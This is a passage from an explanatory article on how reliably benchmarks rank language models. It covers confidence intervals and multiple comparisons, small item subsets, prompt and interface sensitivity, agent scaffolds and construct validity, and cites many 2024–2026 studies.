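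The paper recommends Bayesian or Wilson intervals. A Wilson interval includes every accuracy *p* for which the observed score lies within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of *p*. For 20 out of 20 it runs from 84% to 100%, which is more sensible than the simple interval, which has zero width. For 120 out of 200 the two intervals differ by less than half a percentage point, so the choice matters mostly for topic scores and other small subsets. When two models answer the same small set of questions, the exact test on their disagreements avoids the normal approximation.

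### Ranking many models at once

A table of 20 models contains 190 pairs. If all 20 were equally good and the evaluators tested every pair at the 5% level, they would find nine or ten significant differences by chance, on average. The ranking would also look convincing, because with 200 items and any two models disagreeing on 12% of them, chance alone would put the top model about 6.5 points above the bottom one on average.

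Holm's method is a simple way to keep the chance of even one false difference in the table below 5%. The evaluators sort the *p*-values (the chance of a difference at least this large if the two models were equal) from smallest to largest. They compare the smallest with 0.05/190, the next with 0.05/189 and so on, and stop at the first that exceeds its threshold.

Correcting for multiple comparisons leaves only large gaps statistically significant. On those 200 items, a single comparison planned in advance needs an observed gap of about five points, and the most significant of the 190 needs about nine. A developer who only wants to compare a new model with the 19 others corrects for 19 comparisons, and a gap of about seven points is enough. Deciding beforehand which comparisons matter therefore allows smaller gaps to count as significant.

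### Reporting ties and rank intervals

Evaluators can publish the uncertainty with the ranking. Suppose that, after correction, any two of five models have to be at least five points apart to count as different:

| Model | Score (%) | Tied groups | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | a | 1–2 |
| B | 67 | a, b | 1–4 |
| C | 64 | b | 2–4 |
| D | 63 | b | 2–4 |
| E | 55 | c | 5 |

Models that share a letter are not distinguishable. The groups overlap because B is within five points of both A and C, while A and C are six points apart. If B were in only one group, it would wrongly appear distinguishable from either A or C.

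A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models significantly above it. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number significantly below it. Of the five models, one is significantly above C and one is significantly below it, so C could rank anywhere from second to fourth. A reader who wants the best model should test both A and B, and has little reason to care about C's one-point lead over D.

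*STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of methods that learn from tables containing text, shows ties with a critical-difference diagram. The diagram places each method on a line by its average rank across 108 datasets, and a bar joins methods that a statistical test can't separate. The same format would suit a ranking of language models over many scientific benchmarks. To estimate how stable its ranking is, *STRABLE* compares rankings from two separate sets of 54 datasets. They had a Kendall's tau of about 0.86, so they disagreed on 7% of pairs. *STRABLE* estimates that the ranking from all 108 datasets would disagree with an ideal ranking, based on unlimited datasets, on about 3.5% of pairs. The disagreement between two finite benchmarks is larger because both rankings contain errors.

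The five-point rule in the example is a simplification, since the gap needed to order two models depends on how often they disagree. On 500 items, a four-point gap is 3.7 standard errors for two similar models that disagree on 6% of items, but only 1.6 for two that disagree on 30%. Wang makes a related objection to leaderboards that print one error bar per model, because a single bar can't be right for both comparisons.

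### How small a subset can be

Running thousands of items on every model is expensive, so researchers look for a *micro-benchmark*, a small subset that can replace the full benchmark. *How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) measures a subset's reliability by its *minimum detectable accuracy difference*, the smallest accuracy gap on the full benchmark at which the subset puts two models in the right order at least 80% of the time.

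This standard is much looser than 80% power because the better model only has to score higher on the subset, not significantly higher. In the example with a four-point gap and 12% disagreement, the better model would score higher 80% of the time with about 75 random items, while finding a significant gap that often would take 580. The measure also treats the full benchmark's order as correct, though some of that order may be due to chance.

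The team used the results of 470 open models on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard (a set of reasoning tasks) and of 366 on MMLU. In each of 50 trials, they split the models at random into two groups. They used one group, the source models, to help choose a subset of questions, then used that subset to rank the other group. They grouped pairs of models by the gap between their scores on the full benchmark, in bands half a point wide, and counted how often the subset ordered the pairs in each band the same way as the full benchmark.

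With ten questions, no method could consistently order models less than 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro or 6.5 points apart on GPQA. With ten random questions from MMLU, models had to be 20 points apart to be ordered consistently. For two models two points apart on MMLU-Pro, no ten-question subset got the order right more than 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Ordering two models with close scores often takes about 250 items, and at that size random sampling is competitive with more elaborate methods. Yauney and colleagues report that every method can separate models two points apart with that many items. Elsewhere they report that random sampling and one selection method reached this precision on MMLU with 500 items, so 500 is the safer choice when two-point differences matter.

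People often compare models of similar size, which tend to have similar scores. Among 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters, most scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro, and 51% of the pairs were no more than five points apart. With 25 items, every method had a minimum detectable difference of at least five points. Yauney and colleagues conclude that a 25-item subset is unlikely to preserve those comparisons, but their measure shows only that it orders such pairs correctly less than 80% of the time, so many could still come out in the right order. Even with 1,000 items, most methods could not reliably order the 21% of pairs within two points of each other.

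### Why a high rank correlation can hide this

Kendall's tau counts every pair equally, and in a broad collection of models most pairs are far apart. Suppose 100 models have accuracies spread evenly from 10% to 59%, roughly the range on MMLU-Pro. About 16% of the pairs are within four points of each other. If a subset of the questions ordered those pairs at random and all the others correctly, about 8% of all pairs would be wrong and tau would be 0.84. Most people would consider that a good result, even though the subset would not help anyone choose between two close models.

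Tau also depends on which models are compared. Ten items chosen by the same method gave a tau of 0.73 on BIG-Bench Hard, where model scores ranged from 25% to 75%, and 0.43 on GPQA, where they ranged from 21% to 45%. On both benchmarks, two models had to differ by 6 to 6.5 points for the ten items to order them consistently. Tau was lower on GPQA mostly because many of the models had similar scores.

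The top of a ranking can look stable because most models are far from the leader. With 25 items, about two-thirds of the 8B models were far enough from the leader for the subset to rank them reliably against it, but only a third were far enough from a model in the middle. A consistent first place is therefore weak evidence that a small subset can order the other models.

### Choosing the items

A random subset needs no information about the items. Most alternatives use the marks of models that have already taken the full benchmark.

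Anchor Points, a 2024 method, clusters items that have similar patterns of results across the source models. It picks the most central item from each cluster and weights it by the cluster's size, so one item can represent 300 that sort models in much the same way.

With ten items, this clustering method worked best of the methods Yauney and colleagues tested, but it improved little as the subset grew. With 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, 47% of the clusters contained a single item, while the largest tenth held half the benchmark. One lucky guess on an item from a large cluster could then outweigh many correct answers elsewhere.

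Other methods also use item response theory, which Land and Bikel used to find wrong reference answers, but they leave out the guessing floor and the ceiling. tinyBenchmarks fits each item's difficulty *b* and sharpness *a* to the source models' marks, clusters the items by these values and selects the item nearest the centre of each cluster. It can then estimate a new model's ability θ from its marks on the selected items and predict its marks on the others.

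The theory also shows which item to ask next. An item's *Fisher information*, which measures how much it narrows down θ, is

*I* = *a*² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the model's chance of getting the item right. The information is largest when that chance is even. With *a* = 1, an item at the model's own level has an information of 0.25, while one three units harder has 0.045, so it takes more than five of the hard items to learn as much. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, use this to give each model its own test. They estimate θ after every answer, then ask the remaining item with the most information.

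One study compared an adaptive test with other ways of choosing items, using saved versions of six models from different stages of training. Each method was scored by how well a model's rank on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same ability. With ten items per benchmark, the adaptive test's predictions were off by 10.1 places on average, compared with 20.0 for Anchor Points. With 100 items, its average error was 8.7 places, slightly better than 9.8 for tinyBenchmarks. On MMLU, the adaptive test predicted ranks better than a random subset with fifty times as many items.

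That is a strong result for tracking one model through training. When comparing different models, an adaptive test loses some of the benefit of shared items, and the fitted difficulties must be accurate for every model. For example, a chemistry model may correctly answer items that the source models usually got wrong.

Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, select a fixed subset of items that are informative about the overall score without duplicating one another, then fit a regression that predicts the full score from the marks on those items. With at least 30 source models, this beat random subsets and the other methods on both score error and rank correlation for benchmarks with right-or-wrong marks. But they warn against using it on models much better or worse than the source models, because such models might get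 every selected item right or every one wrong. The newest models, which people most want to rank, may well be that much better than the source models.

### BestRand and the errors that models share

In November, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, proposed a small change to random sampling called BestRand. To choose a subset of *k* items, it works as follows:

1. Draw a random pool of 4*k* items, or the whole benchmark if that is smaller, and run five "probe" models on it.
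2. Compute each probe model's average score on the pool.
3. Draw 128 random subsets of *k* items from the pool and compute the probes' averages on each, using the marks already collected.
4. Keep the subset whose averages are closest to those of the pool, and run every other model on that subset alone.

The method targets an error that models have in common. Language models learn from similar data with similar designs, so they tend to fail on the same items, and a subset with too many hard items lowers all their scores together. If *M* models have marks with standard deviation σ and an average correlation of ρ, the average of their errors has a standard deviation of

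*s* = *c* × σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*M*)

where *c* depends on the size of the subset and is about 1/√*k* for a small part of a large benchmark. Adding models shrinks the second term under the square root but leaves ρ alone. In the example with 200 items, the marks of A and B have a correlation of about 0.75. For 20 models like them, *s* is 3.0 points, and for an unlimited number it is still 2.98. Testing more models therefore can't show whether a subset was unusually hard.

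This shared error cancels out of paired comparisons. BestRand picks a subset of typical difficulty, so it should correct the scores more than the order, and the results fit that closely. These are averages over 44 text benchmarks, with subsets of 5%:

| Method | Score error (points) | Spearman's rho with full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| BestRand | 3.92 | 0.857 |
| Random | 4.60 | 0.855 |
| tinyBenchmarks | 4.94 | 0.841 |
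| Anchor Points | 7.23 | 0.756 |

BestRand reduced the score error by 15% but barely changed the ranking. On 16 benchmarks with images, its rho at this size was 0.840, slightly lower than the 0.850 for random subsets. Ling and colleagues present score error as their main result because the leading methods all preserve rankings well, but for someone who only needs to rank models, their figures support plain random sampling.

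Anchor Points comes last here, though it came first in Yauney and colleagues' ten-item tests. This is probably because Ling and colleagues gave each method only five source models, while Yauney and colleagues used 300. Most of the subsets here were also much larger, since 5% of MMLU-Pro is about 600 items. A team building a new benchmark in a narrow field will rarely have full results from hundreds of models, so the five-model test is closer to its situation.

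For a subset of 100 items, the probes also have to answer 2,000 questions, as many as 20 models would answer on the subset. Using that effort to test models on twice as many random items would probably help more, since increasing the sample from 5% to 10% cut the error of random subsets by 31%. BestRand makes more sense when results from suitable models already exist, or when hundreds of models will be tested on the same subset.

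### Reproducing a score or preserving an order

She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, found an even clearer split between the two goals. They studied a data-analysis agent at Meta, whose developers test each new version on 519 questions, which takes about three hours. One way to save time is caching, which means reusing the usual result for any question that recent versions almost always passed or almost always failed, and running only the rest.

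| Method | Share of questions run (%) | Score error (points) | Spearman's rho | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caching | 20.3 | 7.36 | 0.905 | 0.733 |
| Random | 19.3 | 2.94 | 0.911 | 0.751 |

With caching, the score error was two and a half times as large, but the rankings were nearly as good. Reusing a result gives every version the same score on that question, so even a large error can leave their order unchanged. But it would also hide any real change on those questions, so caching is better suited to small updates than to comparing unrelated models.

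In this setting, a simple adaptive test with 300 questions gave a more accurate order than random subsets, with a tau of 0.92 compared with 0.875. She and Lin estimated the questions' difficulty from 287 earlier runs of the same agent, which is far more relevant data than most scientific benchmarks have. For daily use, they still chose a fixed subset spread evenly over the range of difficulty because it was simpler to run.

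A subset that preserves the order is enough for choosing between models that were all tested on it. But comparing a new model's score on the subset with an old model's published score on the full benchmark can be misleading, because any error in the subset's difficulty affects only the new model. If the subset is three points too hard, it lowers the new model's score by three points relative to the old one's. Evaluators can avoid this by computing the old model's score on the same subset from its published per-question results, or by running the old model again if those results aren't available.

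## Rankings under different prompts, formats and interfaces

Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023, scored 41.8% on MMLU. The test has 14,042 questions, so the 95% confidence interval is narrow, from 41.0% to 42.6%. But *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model scored 66.4% when the correct option was moved to A in every question, and 23.4% when it was moved to D. The model ranked last of 11 on the ordinary test and first when the answer was always A.

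The interval describes how much the score would vary with a different draw of questions in the same format. It contains no information about other formats, because the evaluators used only one. The same is true of a change in wording, number of worked examples, reasoning budget, tools or interface. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, express this by adding terms to the usual model of a test score:

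score = ability + effect of wording + effect of settings + effect of context + random error

Adding questions to a benchmark reduces random error but not the effects of settings and context, which are the same for every question. The effects of wording could average out if each question were phrased independently, but usually the same few people write all the questions in the same style.

### Shared shifts and interactions

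Suppose two models answer the same questions under two prompts:

| | Prompt 1 (%) | Prompt 2 (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72 | 62 | −10 |
| Model B | 68 | 64 | −4 |
| Average | 70 | 63 | −7 |

The average loss of seven points is shared, so it can't change the order. But A loses three points more than the average and B three points less. This *interaction* between model and prompt turns A's four-point lead into a two-point deficit.

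With 10,000 items and 12% disagreement between the models, the standard error of each gap would be about 0.35 points. Both leads would then be far larger than chance would explain, so A would be better with the first prompt and B with the second.

As with extraction losses, the order holds if a change affects the models about equally or if they were far apart to begin with.

### Shuffled options and reworded questions

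In another experiment, Alzahrani and colleagues shuffled the answer options in three MMLU subjects, including college chemistry. Kendall's tau between the rankings of the 11 models before and after was 0.564. (They define their figure as a rescaled tau, but the printed accuracies give 12 reversed pairs out of 55, which is an ordinary tau of 0.564.)

Ten of the 12 reversed pairs include Yi-6b, which lost 8.3 points, or Llama2-13b-chat, which gained 6.0, or both. Among the other nine models, tau is 0.89. The three subjects have only about 300 questions, so chance probably contributed to the reversals too. Smaller changes to the prompt, such as writing "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:", left agreement above 0.9.

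These models are now old, and the team scored them by the probabilities they gave each answer option, without reasoning. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, February 2026) tested 23 newer models on questions that a language model had reworded with either synonyms or a different sentence structure.

| Benchmark | Tau with synonyms | Tau with changed structure |
|---|---|---|
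| MMLU | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD (finding answers in a passage) | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA (following clinical guidelines) | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 7.7 points but hardly changed the ranking. Apart from three very small models, every model lost between 5.7 and 10.2 points, so most of the loss was shared. Those 20 models' scores were also spread over 29 points. On SQuAD, they were within six points of one another by the paper's similarity score, so small differences affected the ranking more. GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th to 12th, and the four models that passed it had been at most 0.4 points behind.

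Kostić and colleagues conclude that leaderboards are brittle. That seems fair for models with similar scores on SQuAD and AMEGA, but their MMLU results are evidence of a very steady ranking. The 7.7-point drop may also overstate how fragile the models are. In one example, the rewording changed "hierarchy of needs", the name of a theory in psychology, to "ladder of necessities", which might make a student miss the question too. Many terms in chemistry and physics also lose their meaning when replaced by a synonym, so an expert should check reworded items before anyone uses them.

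### Why some changes disturb the order more

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of changes. It adds typos, splits words, pads prompts with quotation marks or blank lines, and paraphrases questions. A single change altered the order of six open models in 63% of cases. This figure exaggerates the disruption, because one swap between neighbouring models counts as an altered order but still leaves Spearman's rho between the two rankings at 0.94.

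The type of change made a large difference. Without worked examples, the average rho was 0.63 to 0.67 for padding with quotation marks or newlines, and 0.87 to 0.91 for splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation. The accuracy losses suggest why. Each figure below is the largest drop within a group of changes, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Model | Word-level changes (points lost) | Padding (points lost) |
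|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 |
| Qwen 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 |
| Qwen 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 |

Word-level changes lowered all six models' scores by similar amounts, between 7 and 9.5 points. Padding, such as a stray newline, lowered one model's score four times as much as another's. Rankings change only when models lose different amounts, so the average loss is a poor guide to how much the order will change.

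Romanou and colleagues also split the variance in each model's scores into a part due to differences in question difficulty and a part due to the model answering the same question correctly under one prompt and incorrectly under another. The second part made up more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA. They ran each condition only once, so this share includes ordinary randomness in responses and is an upper limit on the effect of the prompt. They suggest that models have become similarly competent on these benchmarks and now differ mainly in their sensitivity to the prompt. On GPQA, which is hard for small open models, guessing seems a likelier explanation, since any change to the prompt can change a guess.

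Rankings were steadier when the prompt included worked examples, with rho rising to 0.73 for the most disruptive padding and about 0.95 for the mildest changes. But scores can also depend on how the examples are formatted. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, tried 30 characters as the separator between examples. MMLU accuracy varied by 18 to 29 points for three open models, and any of the three could rank first, depending on the separator. GPT-4o ranged from 33.0% with a question mark to 78.6% with an at sign, though the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. Telling the model which separator to expect made the scores more stable.

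### How much of this is a marking problem?

Some apparent sensitivity to prompts comes from the marking, since a new prompt can change the form of an answer and a rigid extraction rule may then miss it. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, ran models with 12 prompt templates and marked them in two ways. Conventional scoring used option probabilities for multiple-choice questions and rules for most others. The alternative was a judge model that read the written response. These are the average rhos between templates:

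| Benchmark | Four open models, option probabilities | Same four, judge model | All seven models, judge model |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

On a set of mathematics problems, where the rules could recognise equivalent formulas, conventional marking and the judge both gave a rho of 0.96.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of marking. The evidence is good for ARC-Challenge and weaker for GPQA Diamond. When people checked one model's answers to 50 GPQA Diamond questions, only 52% of the questions had the same mark under all 12 templates, compared with 86% on ARC-Challenge. The rise from 0.50 to 0.90 comes from adding three commercial models to the ranking, probably because they were well ahead of the open ones, and not from prompts or marking.

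Rewording a judge model's prompt can also change model rankings. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rankings produced with different wordings of the judge's instructions had an average tau of 0.18 on one question-answering task, though each ranking used only 100 samples.

### Reasoning budgets

Length limits and reasoning settings interact strongly with models, because some need far more text than others to reach an answer. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, gave four open models seven different token limits. The leader on GPQA-Diamond changed twice:

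| Token limit | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | Llama-3 8B, 21.2% | Llama-3.3 70B, 13.6% |
| 1,024 | Llama-3.3 70B, 40.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 27.8% |
| 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% | Llama-3.3 70B, 50.0% |

The scores at 512 tokens are below the 25% expected from guessing because responses cut off by the limit count as wrong. The small Llama model presumably led because its responses were short. The one-point gap at 4,096 tokens could easily be chance, and that limit was still too low for Qwen-3 32B, whose responses were cut off on 60% of the questions.

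Guedes de Souza and Panisson also compared the four models on only the questions that all of them had finished, to separate reasoning from brevity. On a set of 500 mathematics problems with a 4,096-token limit, GPT-OSS 20B ranked first on the full set, but Qwen-3 32B ranked first on the problems that every model had finished. Those problems are probably easier than the rest, so the second comparison is also biased.

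Newer models also differ in how reasoning settings affect their scores. In *PointerBench* (2026), a test of finding the right place on a computer screen, switching from no reasoning to low reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 51.6% to 70.8% and slightly lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Turning reasoning off for every model would put Luna at a large disadvantage, even though the setting would be the same for all.

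### From the programming interface to the chat window

Evaluators usually send questions through an API, an interface for programs, while most people use a chatbot on a website, which adds hidden instructions and other software around the model. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) compared the two interfaces in September for seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They sent identical questions from nine benchmarks through both interfaces within seconds of each other, five times each, with memory off. They also turned off web search and other tools where they could, and otherwise told the model not to search.

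Scores were 3.4 points lower in the chat window on average. The mean rho between the API and chat rankings was 0.52, and two pairs from the same companies changed order:

| Benchmark | System | API (%) | Chat window (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ (social bias) | GPT 5.4 Thinking | 92.8 | 90.8 |
| BBQ | GPT 5.3 Instant | 91.5 | 93.9 |
| WinoGrande (resolving pronouns) | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.4 | 88.3 |
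| WinoGrande | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87.3 | 89.0 |

Rankings again agreed less when scores were close together. Rho was 0.11 on MMLU, where scores ran from about 92% to 96%, and 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge where they ran from about 12% to 63%. A rho based on seven systems is imprecise (for random orders, it is above 0.4 or below -0.4 about a third of the time), but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

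Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the chat results through the API. Adding publicly circulated versions of the chat interface's hidden instructions reduced the average absolute gap only from 6.5 to 6.4 points, and changing the sampling and reasoning settings didn't explain the gap either. They couldn't confirm that the chat interface and the API used exactly the same model, so part of the gap may be a difference between models. The cause hardly matters to someone who works in the chat window, because the API score comes from a different product either way.

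### Agents, and why more tasks may not help

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a code editor or a browser. The software that supplies the tools and carries out the model's actions is its *scaffold*. In October, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 29,923 agent runs on nine benchmarks, three of them scientific: SciCode, ScienceAgentBench and CORE-Bench Hard. They asked how well a leaderboard measures differences between models that would persist with other tasks and scaffolds. With *t* tasks and *k* scaffolds,

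reliability = *M* / (*M* + *TM*/*t* + *SM*/*k* + *E*/(*tk*))

*M* is the variance between models. *TM* is the variance from particular models suiting particular tasks, and *SM* is the same for scaffolds. *E* is everything left over, including differences between repeated runs of one agent on one task. The data had few repeated runs, so the team couldn't separate that randomness from the rest of *E*. The formula leaves out the effect of a scaffold that helps every model equally, because it raises all their scores by the same amount.

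As *t* grows, the second and fourth terms of the denominator approach zero, but *SM*/*k* doesn't change. If *SM* equals *M* and there are two scaffolds, reliability can't exceed 1/(1 + 1/2) = 0.67, however many tasks the evaluators add. Adding a third scaffold raises this limit to 0.75.

In the real data, reliability for ranking models ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, and unlimited extra tasks would have raised it by at most 0.10. On Online-Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks, it would have risen from 0.148 to 0.153. Adding tasks alone could raise reliability above 0.75 only on SciCode and CORE-Bench Hard.

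Rankings of complete systems (one model with one scaffold) had a reliability of 0.94 to 0.99. A laboratory that plans to use a listed system unchanged can therefore trust the order much more than one that plans to run the model in its own software. The figures for models are uncertain because each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, the estimated agreement between scaffolds was 0.15, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.58.

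Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks raised projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75, but only for judging which model is the best agent overall. It wouldn't help someone choose an agent for scientific code.

### Fixing, averaging or tuning the prompt

Testing every model with the same prompt shows which model is best with that prompt. This result is useful to a laboratory that has already built the prompt into its software. It is weaker evidence for a general ranking, because the prompt may happen to suit one model better than the others.

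Averaging scores over many prompts shows which model does best across the different ways people phrase things. If the gap between two models varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of four points, the standard error from the choice of prompt is four points with one prompt and 1.4 with eight drawn at random. Evaluators can use all eight without running extra queries by randomly assigning one to each item and giving every model the same assignment. The result still depends on which prompts are in the set, since prompts full of typos represent different users from careful paraphrases.

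*MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, tested 15 models with three prompts. The typical model's overall score varied across prompts by about 14% of the gap between the best and worst models. But the rank correlation between prompts (tau) averaged only 0.68, because models in the middle of the ranking often swapped places while the top and bottom groups stayed apart. Averaging scores across prompts is therefore most useful for choosing among models in the middle.

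Tuning a prompt for each model shows how well the models can perform with prompts that suit them. This is useful to a company that will spend weeks on one model, and it avoids penalising a model for an unsuitable format. But a fair comparison requires equal tuning effort for every model, which outsiders can't easily check. In *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026), when prompts were compared on 50 GSM8K questions, the same prompt scored best in only about 40% of comparisons between random seeds. Evaluators should choose the prompt on one set of items and report the score on another, so that lucky choices don't inflate the results.

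For a public scientific benchmark, averaging scores over a small set of sensible prompts seems the best default. Evaluators can also publish the score for each prompt, for readers who use only one.

### A stability check

Evaluators can measure how well a ranking holds by running every model under every condition on the same items. An invented example with four models:

| Model | Baseline (%) | Reworded (%) | Options shuffled (%) | Chat window (%) |
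|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | 66 | 73 | 70 |
| B | 71 | 65 | 66 | 69 |
| C | 69 | 60 | 68 | 71 |
| D | 58 | 50 | 57 | 52 |

Rewording lowers every model's score by six to nine points but doesn't change their order. Shuffling mainly lowers B's score, putting it behind C, and in the chat window C passes both A and B. Four of the six pairs (67%) keep their order in all conditions, but only one of the three pairs within five points of each other at baseline, A and B, does so. The second figure is more useful to a reader choosing between close models, because D scores so far below the others that the three pairs including it are easy to rank.

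The check works like this:

1. Choose the conditions before seeing any results, and include only those that users might plausibly meet. Six or eight are probably enough.
2. Run the baseline twice. Pairs that change order between two identical runs show how much of the movement is ordinary randomness.
3. For each pair, record which model leads in each condition.
4. Report the share of pairs that keep their order in each condition and in all of them, separately for close pairs. The share that holds in all conditions can only fall as conditions are added, so it means little without their number.
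5. Test whether important reversals could be chance. For each item, subtract the gap between the two models' marks in one condition from the gap in the other, then average over items.

The last step needs more items than a single comparison of two models, because both gaps have sampling error. In the earlier example with two prompts, the gap changes by six points. If the models disagree on 12% of items under each prompt and the two gaps vary independently across items, the standard error of that change is 3.5 points with 200 items. Detecting a six-point change 80% of the time would take about 520 items. Both gaps usually depend on the same hard items, which should reduce this number somewhat.

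Evaluators can use a clustered bootstrap to estimate a confidence interval for the share of stable pairs. Jo and Wilson recommend this method for average accuracy under rewording. Evaluators draw items at random with replacement, keeping all versions of an item together, then recompute the share. They repeat this about a thousand times.

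## Whether a ranking reflects the scientific ability it names

A ranking can pass every stability check and still mislead, because the test may measure something other than what its makers say it measures. Suppose a benchmark is meant to test reasoning about organic reactions, and all its questions come from popular textbooks. Three models answer them, along with a second set of reactions that follow the same rules but have never appeared in print:

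| Model | Textbook reactions (%) | Unpublished reactions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 52 |
| B | 84 | 63 |
| C | 78 | 70 |

A test is *reliable* if it ranks models in the same order with any half of the questions, any sensible prompt and any competent grader. *Construct validity* is how well a benchmark measures the ability it is said to measure. The textbook test might be reliable, but the models rank in the opposite order on the unpublished reactions, so the textbook scores probably reflect how many answers each model remembers. Those scores have little validity as a measure of reasoning, though they might have plenty as a measure of recall.

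### Four kinds of evidence

Nobody can observe a model's reasoning ability directly, so evaluators have to argue for a benchmark's validity from indirect evidence. Psychologists have the same problem with intelligence and personality, and *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) adapts their terms to language models.

*Content validity* is how well a benchmark's questions cover the field or ability being tested. *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models* (Runcie, Deane and Imrie, 2025) counts 214 chemistry questions in GPQA: 144 organic, 64 general, three inorganic, two analytical and one physical. A high score on these questions is decent evidence of ability in organic chemistry but almost no evidence of ability in physical chemistry.

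*Convergent validity* means that tests of the same ability rank models similarly. If two teams write separate tests of reaction prediction and get different rankings, at least one test may be measuring something else. Noise also lowers agreement, as a formula from Charles Spearman (1904) shows:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

Reliability here is the correlation between two equivalent versions of one test. Two tests of exactly the same ability will correlate at only 0.7 if each has a reliability of 0.7.

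A test has *discriminant validity* if its results agree less with tests of other abilities than with tests of the same ability. Chemists work out molecular structures from NMR spectra, which show how atomic nuclei respond in a magnetic field. If a ranking of models on NMR questions matches a ranking on chemical facts as closely as it matches another NMR ranking, the rankings provide no evidence that the NMR questions measure skill with spectra.

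A test has *predictive validity* if its scores predict performance elsewhere. A good test of retrosynthesis (planning how to make a molecule by working backwards from it) should predict which model proposes routes that work. Decision accuracy applies the same idea to a choice between options by measuring how often the winner of an inexpensive test also wins in the setting that matters.

### What 445 benchmark papers report

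Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. A keyword search and a language-model filter reduced these to 522, and 29 experts then selected 445 and answered a set of questions about each.

| Practice | Share of papers (%) |
|---|---|
| Define the ability they measure | 78.2 |
| Present some evidence of construct validity | 53.4 |
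| Take items only from readily available datasets | 12.3 |
| Take some items that way | 27.0 |
| Choose at least some items at random | 17.1 |
| Use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0 |

About 39% of the papers used convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data is at hand (third and fourth rows combined). The paper's recommendations give only the 27.0%, which seems to leave out the papers that used only convenience sampling. They also describe the 17.1% as random or stratified sampling, but in the results that figure covers random sampling alone.

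Convenience sampling can weaken content validity in ways that are easy to miss. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones. Chemistry exams with round concentrations probably have the same problem.

The 53.4% is a generous count, since it includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. All the figures are somewhat rough. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review leaves out specialist journals, where some chemistry and materials benchmarks appear, and practice there could be better or worse.

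### Rankings that follow the format of the test

Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to check convergent and discriminant validity together in 1959. The idea is to measure several abilities, each with several methods, and see which tests agree. Suppose evaluators measure recall and reasoning in chemistry, each with a multiple-choice test and a short-answer test. The correlations between the four rankings might look like either of these columns:

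| Pair of tests | If ability matters most | If format matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Same ability, different format | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Different ability, same format | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Different ability and format | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted this check to existing benchmarks. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 on capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge and 39 on safety. They dropped four benchmarks because the models' scores were too similar and four because answer formatting distorted the rankings.

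On the remaining 48, rankings from reasoning tests often agreed with rankings from knowledge tests as closely as they agreed with each other. The team also analyzed individual answers by taking pairs of benchmarks, fitting either one ability score per model or a separate score for each benchmark, and predicting answers they had held back. Separate scores raised the AUC of the predictions by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks and by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. If reasoning and knowledge were distinct, separate scores should improve predictions more for the mixed pair.

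The method can detect a difference when there is one. Separate scores helped much more, by 0.062, when one benchmark tested whether models refuse harmful requests and the other whether they wrongly refuse harmless ones.

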